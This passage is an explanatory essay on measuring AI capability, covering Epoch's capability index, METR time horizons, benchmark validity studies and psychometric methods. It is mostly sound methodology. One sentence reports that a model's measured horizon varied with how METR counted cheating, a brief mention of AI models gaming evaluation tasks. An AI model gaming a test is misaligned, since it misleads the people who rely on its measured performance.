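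Other changes of scale can even reverse which of two improvements is larger. Ho and colleagues estimated capabilities of 1.01 for GPT-3, 1.62 for GPT-4 and 2.61 for GPT-5, when they included data from before 2023. The table shows the same estimates on three scales:

| Scale | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Larger improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.01 | 1.62 | 2.61 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
| exp(C) | 2.7 | 5.1 | 13.6 | GPT-4 to GPT-5, by a wider margin |
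| 1 − exp(−C) | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.93 | GPT-3 to GPT-4 |

Many people had found GPT-5 the less impressive step, which puzzled Ho and colleagues. They suggested that many notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the change less striking, or that their estimates for early models were unreliable because the data were sparse. Lewis thinks there is nothing to explain, because the sizes of the gaps come from the modelling assumptions and need not match people's impressions.

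### Human time as a unit

Time horizons seem to avoid this difficulty, because minutes are a real unit with a true zero. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs each model on the same tasks, and fits the model's success against the logarithm of task length:

chance of success = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task and h is the model's horizon, the length at which the curve crosses 50%. If α is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the odds of success are h to t. A model with a horizon of 60 minutes would complete two-thirds of 30-minute tasks and a fifth of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, which METR also reports, would be 15 minutes.

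This is Epoch's equation with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. METR measures difficulty by timing people, whereas Epoch has to estimate it from scores. METR publishes h, while Epoch publishes the equivalent of log h. A straight line on Epoch's graph and an exponential curve on METR's can therefore show the same trend in different units.

Capability scores appear to rise roughly in line with the logarithm of METR's time horizons. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line relating the two, using about 60% of the models that both had covered and keeping the rest to check it. The line accounted for 85% of the variation. It puts GPT-4's horizon at about 4 minutes and GPT-5's at about 3 hours. Epoch AI reported that when it launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. Lewis found that even the simple percentage of METR's tasks that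 a model completes can be converted in this way, with about 6 percentage points per doubling. The ECI and the horizon can therefore be consistent with the same pace of progress, but this doesn't prove that they measure the same thing, since both rise with each new generation of models.

Lewis gives an example of treating minutes as units of capability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719, a gain of 426 minutes. On this reading, one version change advanced AI further than all the work from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which adds up to only 293 minutes. In doublings, the same change is only 1.3, compared with about six from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5.

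Lewis concedes that this comparison may be unfair. On the 80% horizon, the step to Opus 4.6 is only 40% as large as all the growth before it. Estimates for the strongest models are also very uncertain. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon, for example, varied by more than four doublings depending on how METR counted cheating. But on any exponential curve, growth over a long enough recent period exceeds all the growth before it. If horizons double every six months, they grow more in any seven months than in all the time before.

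Dividing every time horizon by ten leaves the relative sizes of the gaps between them unchanged. So the Opus comparison would not change even if the horizon for real work were perhaps a tenth as long, as some readers suppose from METR's warnings about its tidy tasks.

Lewis suspects that the exponential growth in time horizons has more to do with people than with AI. The time a person needs for a task seems to grow exponentially as the task gets harder for them. He might need weeks with the textbooks to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics could answer quickly, but few people would say the student is hundreds of times better at mathematics. METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as its hired testers on tasks taken from METR's code. If exponential growth in working time corresponds to linear growth in human ability, exponential growth in horizons may reflect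 linear growth in AI capability.

He accepts that the numbers also fit the opposite view, that time is the true measure of ability and our impressions compress it, as our ears compress loudness. The choice between these views matters less for practical questions. An employer deciding whether to give a model an eight-hour job needs a figure in hours, whether or not hours are units of capability. If METR had timed people who all worked half as fast, every horizon would double, but the number of doublings between two models would stay the same.

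Lizka Vaintrob, whom Lewis cites when he compares benchmarks to funhouse mirrors, is mainly concerned with benchmarks that report the fraction of tasks completed. The choice of tasks determines which parts of the scale are stretched. If 60 of a benchmark's 300 problems depend on one skill, a model that acquires the skill gains 20 percentage points at once, however small the advance. Combining benchmarks may not cancel such distortions, because their designers tend to choose tasks in similar ways. Vaintrob is more comfortable with time horizons because they estimate a quantity in the real world. Lewis agrees that they do, but denies that this makes them linear in capability.

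### Where the ECI's intervals come from

Benchmark scores can rank models even if they are only loosely linked to the ability behind them. But Lewis argues that measuring how far apart the models are would require an almost exact link, like the one between people's 100-metre times and how fast they are.

The intervals on the ECI depend on the curve it assumes. Ho and colleagues tried replacing the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores about equally well (R² of 0.868, against 0.864 for the S-curve). But the two curves can give very different gaps on a single benchmark. The step from 27% to 88% is one and a half times as large as the step from 88% to 98% on the S-curve, and six times as large on the straight line.

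The effect on the whole index is smaller, because a model near the top of one benchmark is usually in the middle of a harder one. Lewis regards the choice of curve as a relatively minor problem. Epoch's scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' simple rank order, so ignoring the intervals between scores makes little difference.

He worries more about the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape and differs only in position and steepness. On any one benchmark, a rise from 88% to 95% must then represent the same gain in capability as a rise from 27% to 50%. Mokken scaling, a method from psychometrics, lets each test have its own rising curve, but it recovers only the order of the test-takers. The Rasch model instead requires every question's curve to be equally steep. If a set of benchmarks met that requirement, gaining one unit of capability would multiply a model's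 odds of success by the same amount on all of them, which would give the unit a definite meaning. But it would still be a unit of success at benchmark questions, and its link to mathematics or coding in general would be as loose as before.

Even in chess, where results are nearly all that people mean by ability, the odds of winning are an imperfect measure of it. The best programs never lose to a human, so their odds of winning are effectively infinite, but few players would say that the programs are infinitely better at chess.

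The psychologist Joel Michell made a similar challenge to psychometrics long before anyone tested language models. He objected that psychologists build their models on the assumption that traits such as intelligence come in measurable amounts, instead of testing it. In one of his arguments, which Lewis discusses, a test has ten questions that work perfectly, so that everyone correctly answers all the questions up to their level and none beyond it. The results would rank people but would not show how far apart they are. Item response theory gets its distances from inconsistency, as when someone misses an easy question and gets a harder one right, so removing the inconsistency would improve the test but destroy the interval scale, which seems strange.

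Lewis's partial answer is that a question gives more information if people become gradually more likely to answer it correctly as their ability rises than if there is a sharp threshold. A perfectly consistent test may therefore not be a better one. This holds only if the inconsistency comes from ability itself, because misreadings and lucky guesses would make the distances partly measure noise.

### Benchmarks that follow the models

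Suppose someone measured progress by counting how many places the top of the ranking had risen. A company with a very strong model could add one place by releasing it at once, or a hundred by releasing it as a series of a hundred small upgrades. Lewis argues that the ECI has a subtler version of this fault. People design benchmarks around tasks that current models can nearly do, so the benchmarks change along with the capability they measure. If capability were levelling off while new benchmarks separated models more and more finely, the two effects could cancel out, and the ECI would still rise steadily.

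Epoch's equation can distinguish these cases by estimating how steep each benchmark's curve is, but only if all the curves have the same shape. School testers face the same difficulty when they join tests for different ages into one scale. Depending on the method, children's progress seems to speed up or slow down as they get older, and testers have little evidence for choosing between the methods. Testers may have hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils, but Lewis counts about 50 benchmarks and 200 models behind the ECI, and most of the models have been tested on only a minority of the benchmarks.

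Ho and colleagues checked how much their results depended on the choice of benchmarks. They refitted their statistical model 100 times with random benchmarks left out, and the median estimate of the best AI models' yearly gain was 0.54 units, compared with 0.55 from the full set. They also found that AI models came out 0.12 units higher on recent benchmarks for which major developers report results than on recent ones for which they don't, a difference that could easily be chance. These checks suggest that the results aren't distorted much by any one faulty benchmark or by optimisation for particular tests, but they can't rule out a distortion that affects most new benchmarks in the same way.

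### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.35 units a year until the spring of 2024 and 0.69 afterwards, an acceleration of 1.95 times. METR had found a similar acceleration, with the doubling time of its time horizons falling from about seven months to four. However, in simulated histories with no acceleration, Ho and colleagues' method wrongly detected one 38% of the time.

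Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a more careful method on four measures, testing how well curves fitted to earlier models predict later ones. The ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks all sped up. A separate straight line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, fit these three measures best. Reasoning models started higher than the others and improved two to three times as fast. An index based on WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests that developers have not trained models for WeirdML's unusual conditions, which allow only five attempts and no outside tools, and notes that there was only about a year of earlier data for comparison. It also warns that the three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, so other abilities may not have accelerated.

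Epoch used the logarithm of the horizon, so "acceleration" means that the horizon in minutes grew faster than exponentially. On a graph of plain minutes, progress was accelerating all along. A smooth change of scale can bend a straight line into a curve but can't create a sharp corner, so if the trend turned abruptly in 2024, either progress changed then or the scale has a flaw at the level models had reached.

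Lewis suspects that the bend in the index comes from its scale. Benchmark designers released many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning from 2024 onwards, just as reasoning models appeared. In Epoch's data, these newer benchmarks are on average about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones. As they came to dominate the index, its single scale may have shifted towards what reasoning models do best, making those models appear to pull ahead faster than they would have on the older mix of tests. WeirdML, which is the same benchmark throughout and has a shallow curve, shows no bend.

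METR's task set also combines two kinds of task. The easiest quarter are mostly single software actions that take people very little time, and most of the rest are longer projects. Models' progress speeds up at about the point where they can complete the short actions and start to complete the projects. A long task should separate models more sharply than a short one. If a task requires 20 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete it 36% of the time, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete it 67% of the time.

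METR fits one curve to all of a model's results, so the curve is a compromise between the two kinds of task. Oddly, according to Lewis, changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passes all the short tasks it failed lowers its estimated horizon by about a quarter. The curve gets steeper to match the perfect results on short tasks, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

If Lewis is right, the agreement between the ECI and time horizons is weak evidence of a real acceleration, because Epoch and METR both started giving reasoning tests to reasoning models at about the same stage. He doesn't claim to have proved this. The newer benchmarks could be steeper while capability also sped up, and older ones may look shallow only because recent models score close to the maximum on them. His explanation seems stronger for METR, whose method can't allow for differences in steepness between tasks. Epoch's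 method can, so for the ECI his explanation also depends on the newer benchmarks measuring a somewhat different mix of abilities.

Some comparisons don't depend on what the units mean. In scores published by Epoch AI, the reasoning model o1-mini reached 136.8 in September 2024, five months before GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, reached 136.5 in February 2025. To compare how fast reasoning and non-reasoning models improved without relying on the units, Epoch would have to time how long each group took to cross the same range of the index.

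### What AI has in place of fixed points

Lewis argues that AI researchers have very few outside reference points like the fixed points thermometer makers used, and that their measures show trends with different shapes, whereas the better thermometers gave nearly the same readings. He is somewhat hopeful, because researchers can reset a model and test it again, which they can't do with a person. The laws relating a model's size and training to its prediction errors are also fairly regular, and might one day support a theory that does for capability what the theory of heat engines did for temperature.

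Until then, he recommends asking narrower questions. Someone who wants to know whether AI is a serious cybersecurity risk can look at incidents and insurance premiums. For AI in general, he thinks economic figures are the least bad summary, because people already know why they care about money and jobs. Economic figures don't closely track the time horizon. Horizons grew from about one hour to five in 2025 and 2026, while METR's studies of programmers found effects ranging from 20% slower work to 20% faster. Economic trends can also mislead. One reader replied to Lewis that, on its current trend, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

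Another reader claimed that almost everyone who works on these measures agrees with Lewis. Epoch AI's published position is close to his in some respects. Ho and colleagues write that it is unclear what a capability score of 3 means, and Epoch warns that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. But Epoch also holds that a change in the slope of the index shows faster or slower progress, which Lewis disputes.

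### Which claims need only the order

If the ECI and time horizons give only the order of models' capabilities, some common claims are safe and others are not:

| Claim | Does it hold if only the order is known? |
|---|---|
| Model A is more capable than model B. | Yes, if the benchmarks represent capability. |
| Model A reached this level five months before model B. | Yes. Only the months need a unit. |
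| These models crossed the same range in half the time. | Yes, for the same reason. |
| The time horizon has doubled. | Yes, as a statement about the length of tasks. |
| The model is twice as capable. | No. |
| GPT-5 was a bigger advance than GPT-4. | No. |
| Capability is growing linearly, or exponentially. | No. |
| Progress in capability has accelerated. | No, unless the comparison covers the same range. |

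Lewis thinks people can do slightly better than this. Most people would agree that the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States, even though they have no unit of democracy. Similar judgements about AI could rule out absurd scales, but they are too rough to show that one year's progress was 1.95 times another's.

The order can also be wrong, because the index reduces every model to one number and so hides differences such as the Claude models' relative weakness at vision. Someone who cares more about images than code might reasonably rank the models differently. Epoch publishes separate indices for some fields, but scales each one to match the general index. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, they therefore can't show whether mathematics is improving faster than software engineering.

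Forecasters can still use a straight line on the ECI without believing that its units are equal amounts of capability. They can convert the forecast into scores on particular benchmarks and see whether later models achieve them. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made this way in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Converting to benchmark scores also makes the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 easier to interpret. In Epoch AI's published scores, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 7% of the problems in a mock mathematics competition and 1% of those in the much harder FrontierMath, while GPT-5 solved 87% and 25%.

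## Ways to test a claim about the quantity itself

A forecaster can turn an index back into benchmark scores, but the scores may not measure reasoning, bias or whatever else the benchmarks are meant to measure. To check, researchers need evidence that doesn't share the scores' weaknesses. They can look for it in tests with a different format, in ratings of what each question requires, in people's work outside the test or in the computations inside the model.

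### Several traits, several methods

Two tests can agree because they measure the same trait or because they use the same method. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell, of Campbell's law, and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix to tell these cases apart. A researcher measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and compares the correlations between all the tests.

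Suppose that a school tests French and history, each with a multiple-choice paper and an interview. In every test, knowledge of the subject accounts for 25% of the variation in scores, skill with the format for 64% and luck for the other 11%. Suppose also that these causes are uncorrelated, so pupils who know more French don't tend to know more history. The correlations are then:

| Tests | What they share | Correlation |
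|---|---|---|
| Two multiple-choice French papers | Subject and format | 0.89 |
| Multiple-choice French and multiple-choice history | Format | 0.64 |
| Multiple-choice French and French interview | Subject | 0.25 |
| Multiple-choice French and history interview | Nothing | 0 |

Most of the agreement between the two French papers comes from the pupils' skill with multiple-choice questions, so a school that compared only those two papers might mistake them for an excellent measure of French.

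*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), a paper on ergonomic assessments, lists Campbell and Fiske's rules for reading such results. Tests of one trait by different methods should agree well, and better than tests of different traits do, even when those tests share a method. The French paper and the French interview fail this comparison because their correlation is 0.25, lower than the 0.64 between tests of different traits that share a method.

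The matrix can show the effect of a method only if the researcher varies that method. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) compares models' scores on two personality questionnaires. It requires correlations between matching traits to exceed those between different traits by more than 0.40 on average. This guards against a bias that raises every correlation equally, but both questionnaires use much the same method. A model that has learned how extraverts answer such questions could give consistent answers on both without behaving like an extravert. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) makes a stronger comparison, between the models' descriptions of themselves and human ratings of 2,500 of their responses to other prompts, and finds that the two diverge.

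### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted Campbell and Fiske's method to 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety. They ran 53 models on all of them and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure. They excluded four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four with formatting problems, and compared how the other 48 ranked the models.

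Two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they didn't. One shared ability predicted the answers to individual reasoning and knowledge questions about as well as two separate abilities did. Among the safety benchmarks, even two benchmarks of bias, or two of refusing harmful requests, often ranked the models quite differently, and some correlations were negative. Desai and colleagues don't take this as proof that the benchmarks are bad, because a concept such as bias may cover several things that don't necessarily correlate.

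The benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal come in more than one format, which helps separate the effect of format from that of concept. Sharing a format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did (regression coefficients of 0.28 and 0.14). With formats divided only into benchmarks marked by a language model and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.53, and sharing a concept no longer predicted agreement. This resembles the French and history example, but the evidence is less clean because these benchmarks weren't designed to cover every combination of concept and format.

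The method can also pick out a single suspicious benchmark. BBQ is designed to measure social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Desai and colleagues note that recent commercial releases often report this score as their only measure of bias. A developer could therefore report a fall in bias when its model had only become better at reasoning.

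Other benchmarks did well, including OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests. It correlated far more strongly with similar benchmarks than with benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension. The main findings held when the researchers separately analysed models from before and after October 2024.

The analysis doesn't correct for the tendency of better models to score higher on everything, so reasoning and knowledge could still be distinct. Desai and colleagues suggest that future studies subtract the first principal component from the scores, which would serve a similar purpose to the size term in Kearns's structured capabilities model. But if that component partly reflects a real general capability, subtracting it would remove some of what the benchmarks are supposed to measure.

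### Rating what a question demands

Item response theory estimates a question's difficulty from how often models fail it. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, instead rate each question's demands without using any model's results. Their system, ADeLe, has 18 rubrics, each with levels from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven cover cognitive demands such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person. For instance, a puzzle about where someone will look for a marble that another person has moved may be level 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

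OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample of the questions and resolved their disagreements. Agreement between their ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement.

A model's ability on a dimension is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions where no other demand is higher. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. It answered 62% of the 3,785 questions behind that estimate correctly. Repeating the 699 hardest questions 500 times each would lower its accuracy to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. Adding other models to the comparison doesn't change the estimate either, though it can change an estimate from item response theory.

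Zhou and colleagues tested the ratings by prediction. For each of 15 models, they trained a simple classifier to predict from a question's ratings, plus a measure of how easy the answer is to guess, whether the model would get it right. They scored these predictions by the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen success as more likely than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

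| Questions | Average accuracy of the predictions |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 |

A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions matched the 0.84 but scored only 0.79 on new tasks. On new benchmarks, it did much worse than the classifier that used the ratings. The ratings therefore seem to capture something about difficulty that carries over to unfamiliar tests. The predictions got worse mainly for reasoning models, which matters because most leading models are now reasoning models. The strongest model in the study was OpenAI's o1, and few questions in the battery were hard enough to challenge it.

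Good predictions don't show that a model has 18 separate capabilities. Many of the demands rise together across the questions, and Zhou and colleagues found that six of the dimensions predict success almost as well as the full set. A rating can also predict success for the wrong reason, for instance if questions that look like hard reasoning are also long. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that, for economic benchmarks of frontier AI, tests of a benchmark's structure disagree with tests of how well it predicts.

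The ratings can also show whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. In a paper promoting the method, the ADeLe Team compares the dimensions that 14 benchmarks are said to measure with those the ratings suggest they do measure. SciBench, a set of science problems, had the highest score, 40%, because two of the five dimensions that appeared on either list appeared on both. Nine benchmarks scored 0%. The standard is strict because Zhou and colleagues want a benchmark to cover a wide range of difficulty as well as the right subject, so a test with only moderately hard logic problems could fail even though it tests logic.

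### Anchoring the levels to people

Level 4 in reasoning and level 4 in knowledge need not be equally hard. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to give ADeLe's levels a common meaning by tying them to the share of the world's population who could answer correctly:

level = −log_B(share who succeed)

B is the base of the logarithm. If B is 10, a tenth as many people succeed at each level as at the one below, so 1% would succeed at level 2 and 0.1% at level 3.

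Nobody has given these questions to a random sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues took published results from school tests, reasoning tests and a British health study. They told language models who had taken each test and how many had answered each question correctly, then asked what share of the world's population would answer correctly. To check such estimates, they gave the models the results for one group of test-takers, such as the younger ones, and asked them to estimate the result for the whole sample.

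On a set of reasoning questions called ICAR, the estimates were off by only 3 to 4 percentage points on average. On TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, the errors were 12 to 16 points, and the estimates correlated with the true results at only about 0.5 to 0.7. The groups' unadjusted results correlated at about 0.83 with those of the whole TIMSS sample, so the language models seem to have made the TIMSS estimates worse, at least by this measure. Going from a school test to all of humanity is a much larger step, and there is no true figure to check the answer against.

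If all the scales had worked as intended, every dimension would have had a base of about 10. These are some of the bases that Romero and colleagues estimated:

| Dimension | Estimated base |
|---|---|
| Volume (how long the task takes) | 32 |
| Attention | 17 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 |
| Comprehension and expression | About 1 |

Two more levels of volume would therefore cut the share of people who succeed about a thousandfold, compared with about 26-fold for two more levels of knowledge. These results suggest that one can't compare a model's levels across dimensions without recalibrating them, although Zhou and colleagues had described ADeLe's abilities as lying on ratio scales.

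A base of 1 means that people do about equally well at every level. Romero and colleagues conclude that the upper levels of comprehension are too easy and should move down. The rubric also may not describe what makes a text hard for people to understand. For understanding other minds, difficulty even appeared to fall as the level rose, which Romero and colleagues attribute to having too few questions at the higher levels.

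Romero and colleagues deny that it is circular to calibrate a scale on people and then use it to compare people with AI. They point out that one could use the average human foot as a unit of length to measure both feet and other objects. This is a fair defence of the choice of unit, but people can lay a foot against a table and see which is longer, whereas the only evidence that a question requires level 4 comprehension is somebody's rating.

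### Capabilities as dispositions

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* that most AI evaluation isn't measurement. They imagine someone trying to measure the temperature of a cup of tea without a theory of heat. The experimenter collects several tubes of unknown liquids, each with one mark on it, along with a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. Each is put in contact with the tea and counts as a yes if the liquid passes its mark, the chocolate melts or the person flinches. Five of the eight give a yes, so the experimenter concludes that the tea's temperature is 62.5%.

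Hotter tea would usually score higher, so the number has some value. But it depends on which objects the experimenter had available, and it can't be extended to tea hot enough to set off all eight. Voudouris and colleagues think a score of 62.5% on a mathematics benchmark has the same faults.

They also reject item response theory when its only input is a table of models' successes and failures. The method then rates a question as difficult because models fail it, and a model as able because it answers questions that other models fail. These estimates can be useful for comparison, but they don't explain what makes a question hard or show how to write another of the same difficulty. They can also shift when stronger models are added to the sample, even though the older models haven't changed.

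A capability, on their account, is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. A glass is fragile because it would break if something hit it hard enough, whether or not anything ever does. To measure a disposition, Voudouris and colleagues propose four steps:

1. Define the system. A model on its own and the same model behind a safety filter have different dispositions, as a glass does in a padded box.
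2. Propose which features of a task cause success or failure.
3. Measure those features without looking at the system's results.
4. Vary the features and record how the chance of success changes.

They illustrate these steps with arithmetic, where difficulty might depend on the number of steps, the length of the numbers and how much carrying the sums require. Suppose that a model's chance of getting each step right is 99% with two-digit numbers, 95% with four digits and 80% with eight, and that errors at different steps are independent. Its chance of solving a whole problem would then be:

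| Length of numbers | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 digits | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| 4 digits | 95% | 86% | 77% |
| 8 digits | 80% | 51% | 33% |

This model would score 79% on a benchmark with equal numbers of all nine kinds of problem and 55% on one with only eight-digit problems, but the table would be the same in both cases. The table also predicts that the model will solve about 11% of ten-step problems with eight digits, which someone can test.

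Voudouris and colleagues would like to use such predictions for tasks too dangerous to test, such as designing a virus. Evaluators would vary the same demands in harmless tasks and extrapolate, as engineers estimate a material's strength without breaking it. This assumes that the relationship continues beyond the tested range, which it doesn't in Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal type of Goodhart effect.

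### Does the choice of features bring the circle back?

A theory of what makes problems difficult could become circular. Suppose a researcher tries 20 features of arithmetic problems, keeps the three that best predict a model's failures and calls them the demands of arithmetic. Difficulty would then mean whatever the model gets wrong. Measuring features independently of the results helps, because anyone can count digits without running a model. If the theory predicted that the model would solve 11% of the ten-step problems and it solved 60%, the researcher would know that something in the theory was wrong.

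But counting digits and steps doesn't show how they combine to make a problem difficult. In the table, one step with eight digits is slightly easier than five steps with four digits, but it might be harder for another model. To put the problems on one scale of difficulty, a researcher would have to use some test-taker's results to decide how many extra steps add as much difficulty as one extra digit. Thermometer makers faced a similar problem when they needed to know how much a fluid expands for each degree.

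The problem is worse for a broad capability such as reasoning, where no one can count the relevant features. ADeLe's raters follow a written rubric, but their idea of a level 4 problem probably comes partly from experience of which problems people find hard. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that what counts as a capability depends partly on the measuring operations and scales people choose. Voudouris and colleagues think a disposition belongs to the system itself, though they expect the first guesses about its causes to be wrong. Their programme therefore looks like what Chang called epistemic iteration, and it can make progress if researchers test each revised list of features on new problems and new models. Arithmetic is a promising place to start because researchers can list its relevant features, but they have no comparable list for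 a task such as writing a legal argument.

### Making the assumptions explicit

Even for a single question, a model's answer can depend on the wording. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that a benchmark score is always an inference about capability, so evaluators should state the theory behind it. One of their models of a score is:

score = ability on the question + wording + settings + context + chance

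Evaluators who report a plain average in effect treat every term after the first as random error that cancels out. Jo and Wilson think this is somewhat reasonable for people but not for AI models, whose answers can shift systematically with the phrasing of a question or the instructions that accompany it.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 7 out of 10 natural wordings. Its ability on that question is 0.7, but a benchmark with one wording will record either a success or a failure. Evaluators therefore need several wordings of each question. Repeating one wording a hundred times won't help, and adding more questions won't either if one person wrote them all in a style that happens to suit the model. Evaluators also have to assume that the effects of wording average out to zero across all natural wordings, because otherwise they can't tell a hard question from a badly worded one.

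Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model that always succeeds with a certain kind of prompt has the capability, even if it fails with other prompts. Those failures would lower its score under Jo and Wilson's average. A safety evaluator worried about the worst case might prefer the definition, and a company whose staff will phrase requests in many ways might prefer the average.

Jo and Wilson also describe a theory in which a capability is a list of skills, each of which the model either has or lacks. The problem 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction, so a model without subtraction should solve it only by a lucky guess. Under item response theory, two models with the same percentage of correct answers can have different abilities if they miss different questions. Jo and Wilson report that the choice of theory can strongly affect the results. They don't think any theory is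 strictly better than the rest, and they offer a standard card on which evaluators can record and justify their choice. The card would help readers see the assumptions behind a claim about capability, but it wouldn't show that those assumptions are true.

### Outcomes outside the test

If a model really is good at programming, programmers should get more done with it. METR tested this in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards believed it had saved them about 20%.

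This result doesn't depend on a benchmark's questions or scoring, and the random assignment rules out the explanation that developers saved AI for their hardest tasks. But it measures a combination of model, software and person, so a model that can do a task may still slow down someone who has to check its work. The developers knew their code very well, which left less for an AI model to add, and some had little practice with the tools. They also had to meet the projects' standards for documentation and style, which a benchmark's automatic tests don't check.

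When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, returning developers took roughly a fifth less time with AI, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. By then, some developers didn't want to work without AI and held back tasks they might have had to do without it. If AI would have helped most with those tasks, the study underestimated its benefit. The models, the tools and the developers' skill with them had all changed since the first study, so the difference between the two results doesn't measure how much the models improved.

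Voudouris and colleagues raise a similar objection to uplift studies, in which people attempt something dangerous, such as hacking a computer, with an AI model's help. They think the result depends even more on the people than on the model, since teams differ in size, skill and motivation. An outcome study is good evidence about what happens when certain people use a certain tool. To conclude anything about the model alone, researchers would need to repeat the study with other people and other kinds of work.

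### Looking inside the model

Unlike a psychologist, an AI researcher with access to a model can inspect and change any number inside it. Voudouris and colleagues don't think this is necessary for measuring a capability, since one can find the difficulty at which a model fails without knowing why it fails. The model's internals could still provide evidence that doesn't depend on the score.

Suppose two models answer 57 when asked for 38 plus 19, and a researcher suspects that one has memorised the answer. In the other, the researcher finds a component that seems to hold the carried 1. If it does, switching it off should change the answer to 47, because the tens digits, 3 and 1, would then add up to 4 instead of 5. If the model does answer 47, and also drops the carried 1 in other sums, this is strong evidence that it was calculating, because a memorised answer would give no reason to expect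 that particular mistake.

The evidence isn't fully independent of behaviour, because the researcher had to find the component and learn what it does by giving the model sums to solve. Akbay made the same objection to correlating brain scans with IQ. Switching the component off is still better evidence than a correlation, because it tests a specific prediction that could easily have failed.

This is much harder to do for a general capability. Finding the carrying component would show how the model does one kind of problem, but not how good it is at mathematics. Nobody has a theory of which mechanisms make up reasoning, or of how to combine them into a measure of it. Failing to find a mechanism also wouldn't show that the model lacks the capability, since the researcher may have looked for the wrong thing. For now, a model's internals are most useful for choosing between explanations of a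 score, such as memory and calculation.

### Asking concrete questions instead

Evaluators can avoid most of these difficulties by measuring performance on a specific task instead of the general quantity. Jo and Wilson contrast language models with an algorithm that detects a rare disease. Its users know they want to find patients with the disease without too many false alarms, so they can choose measures that fit that goal.

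Suppose that 10 patients out of 1,000 have a disease. An algorithm that declares everyone healthy is right 99% of the time. Another flags 20 patients, 8 of whom are ill. It is right only 98.6% of the time, but it finds 80% of the cases (its recall), and 40% of the patients it flags are ill (its precision). A hospital can see that the second algorithm is better without asking whether either one understands medicine. Doctors will eventually learn who was ill, so the hospital can also check the result against those diagnoses instead of another test score.

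Goodhart's law applies to concrete measures too. If the hospital rewarded recall alone, the developer could reach 100% by flagging everybody. But the hospital would notice the false alarms, because it knows what it wants the algorithm for. This is close to Davies's advice on targets and to Lewis's suggestion of tracking cybersecurity incidents.

However, each answer covers only one use. A company that has tested a model on tax forms has learned little about how it handles contracts, and it would need a new study for every job and perhaps for every new version of the model. A regulator may need an answer before anyone has used the model, or about a task that no one can safely test, and incident figures are available only after harm has occurred.

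A working measure of general capability could also explain failures. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model with an ability of 2 on some dimension facing a task that demands 4. One would expect the model to fail that task and others with the same demand. Without such a measure, people will still guess that a model that handles tax forms well can probably manage invoices. But nobody has written down or tested the idea of what the two jobs have in common, which that guess depends on.
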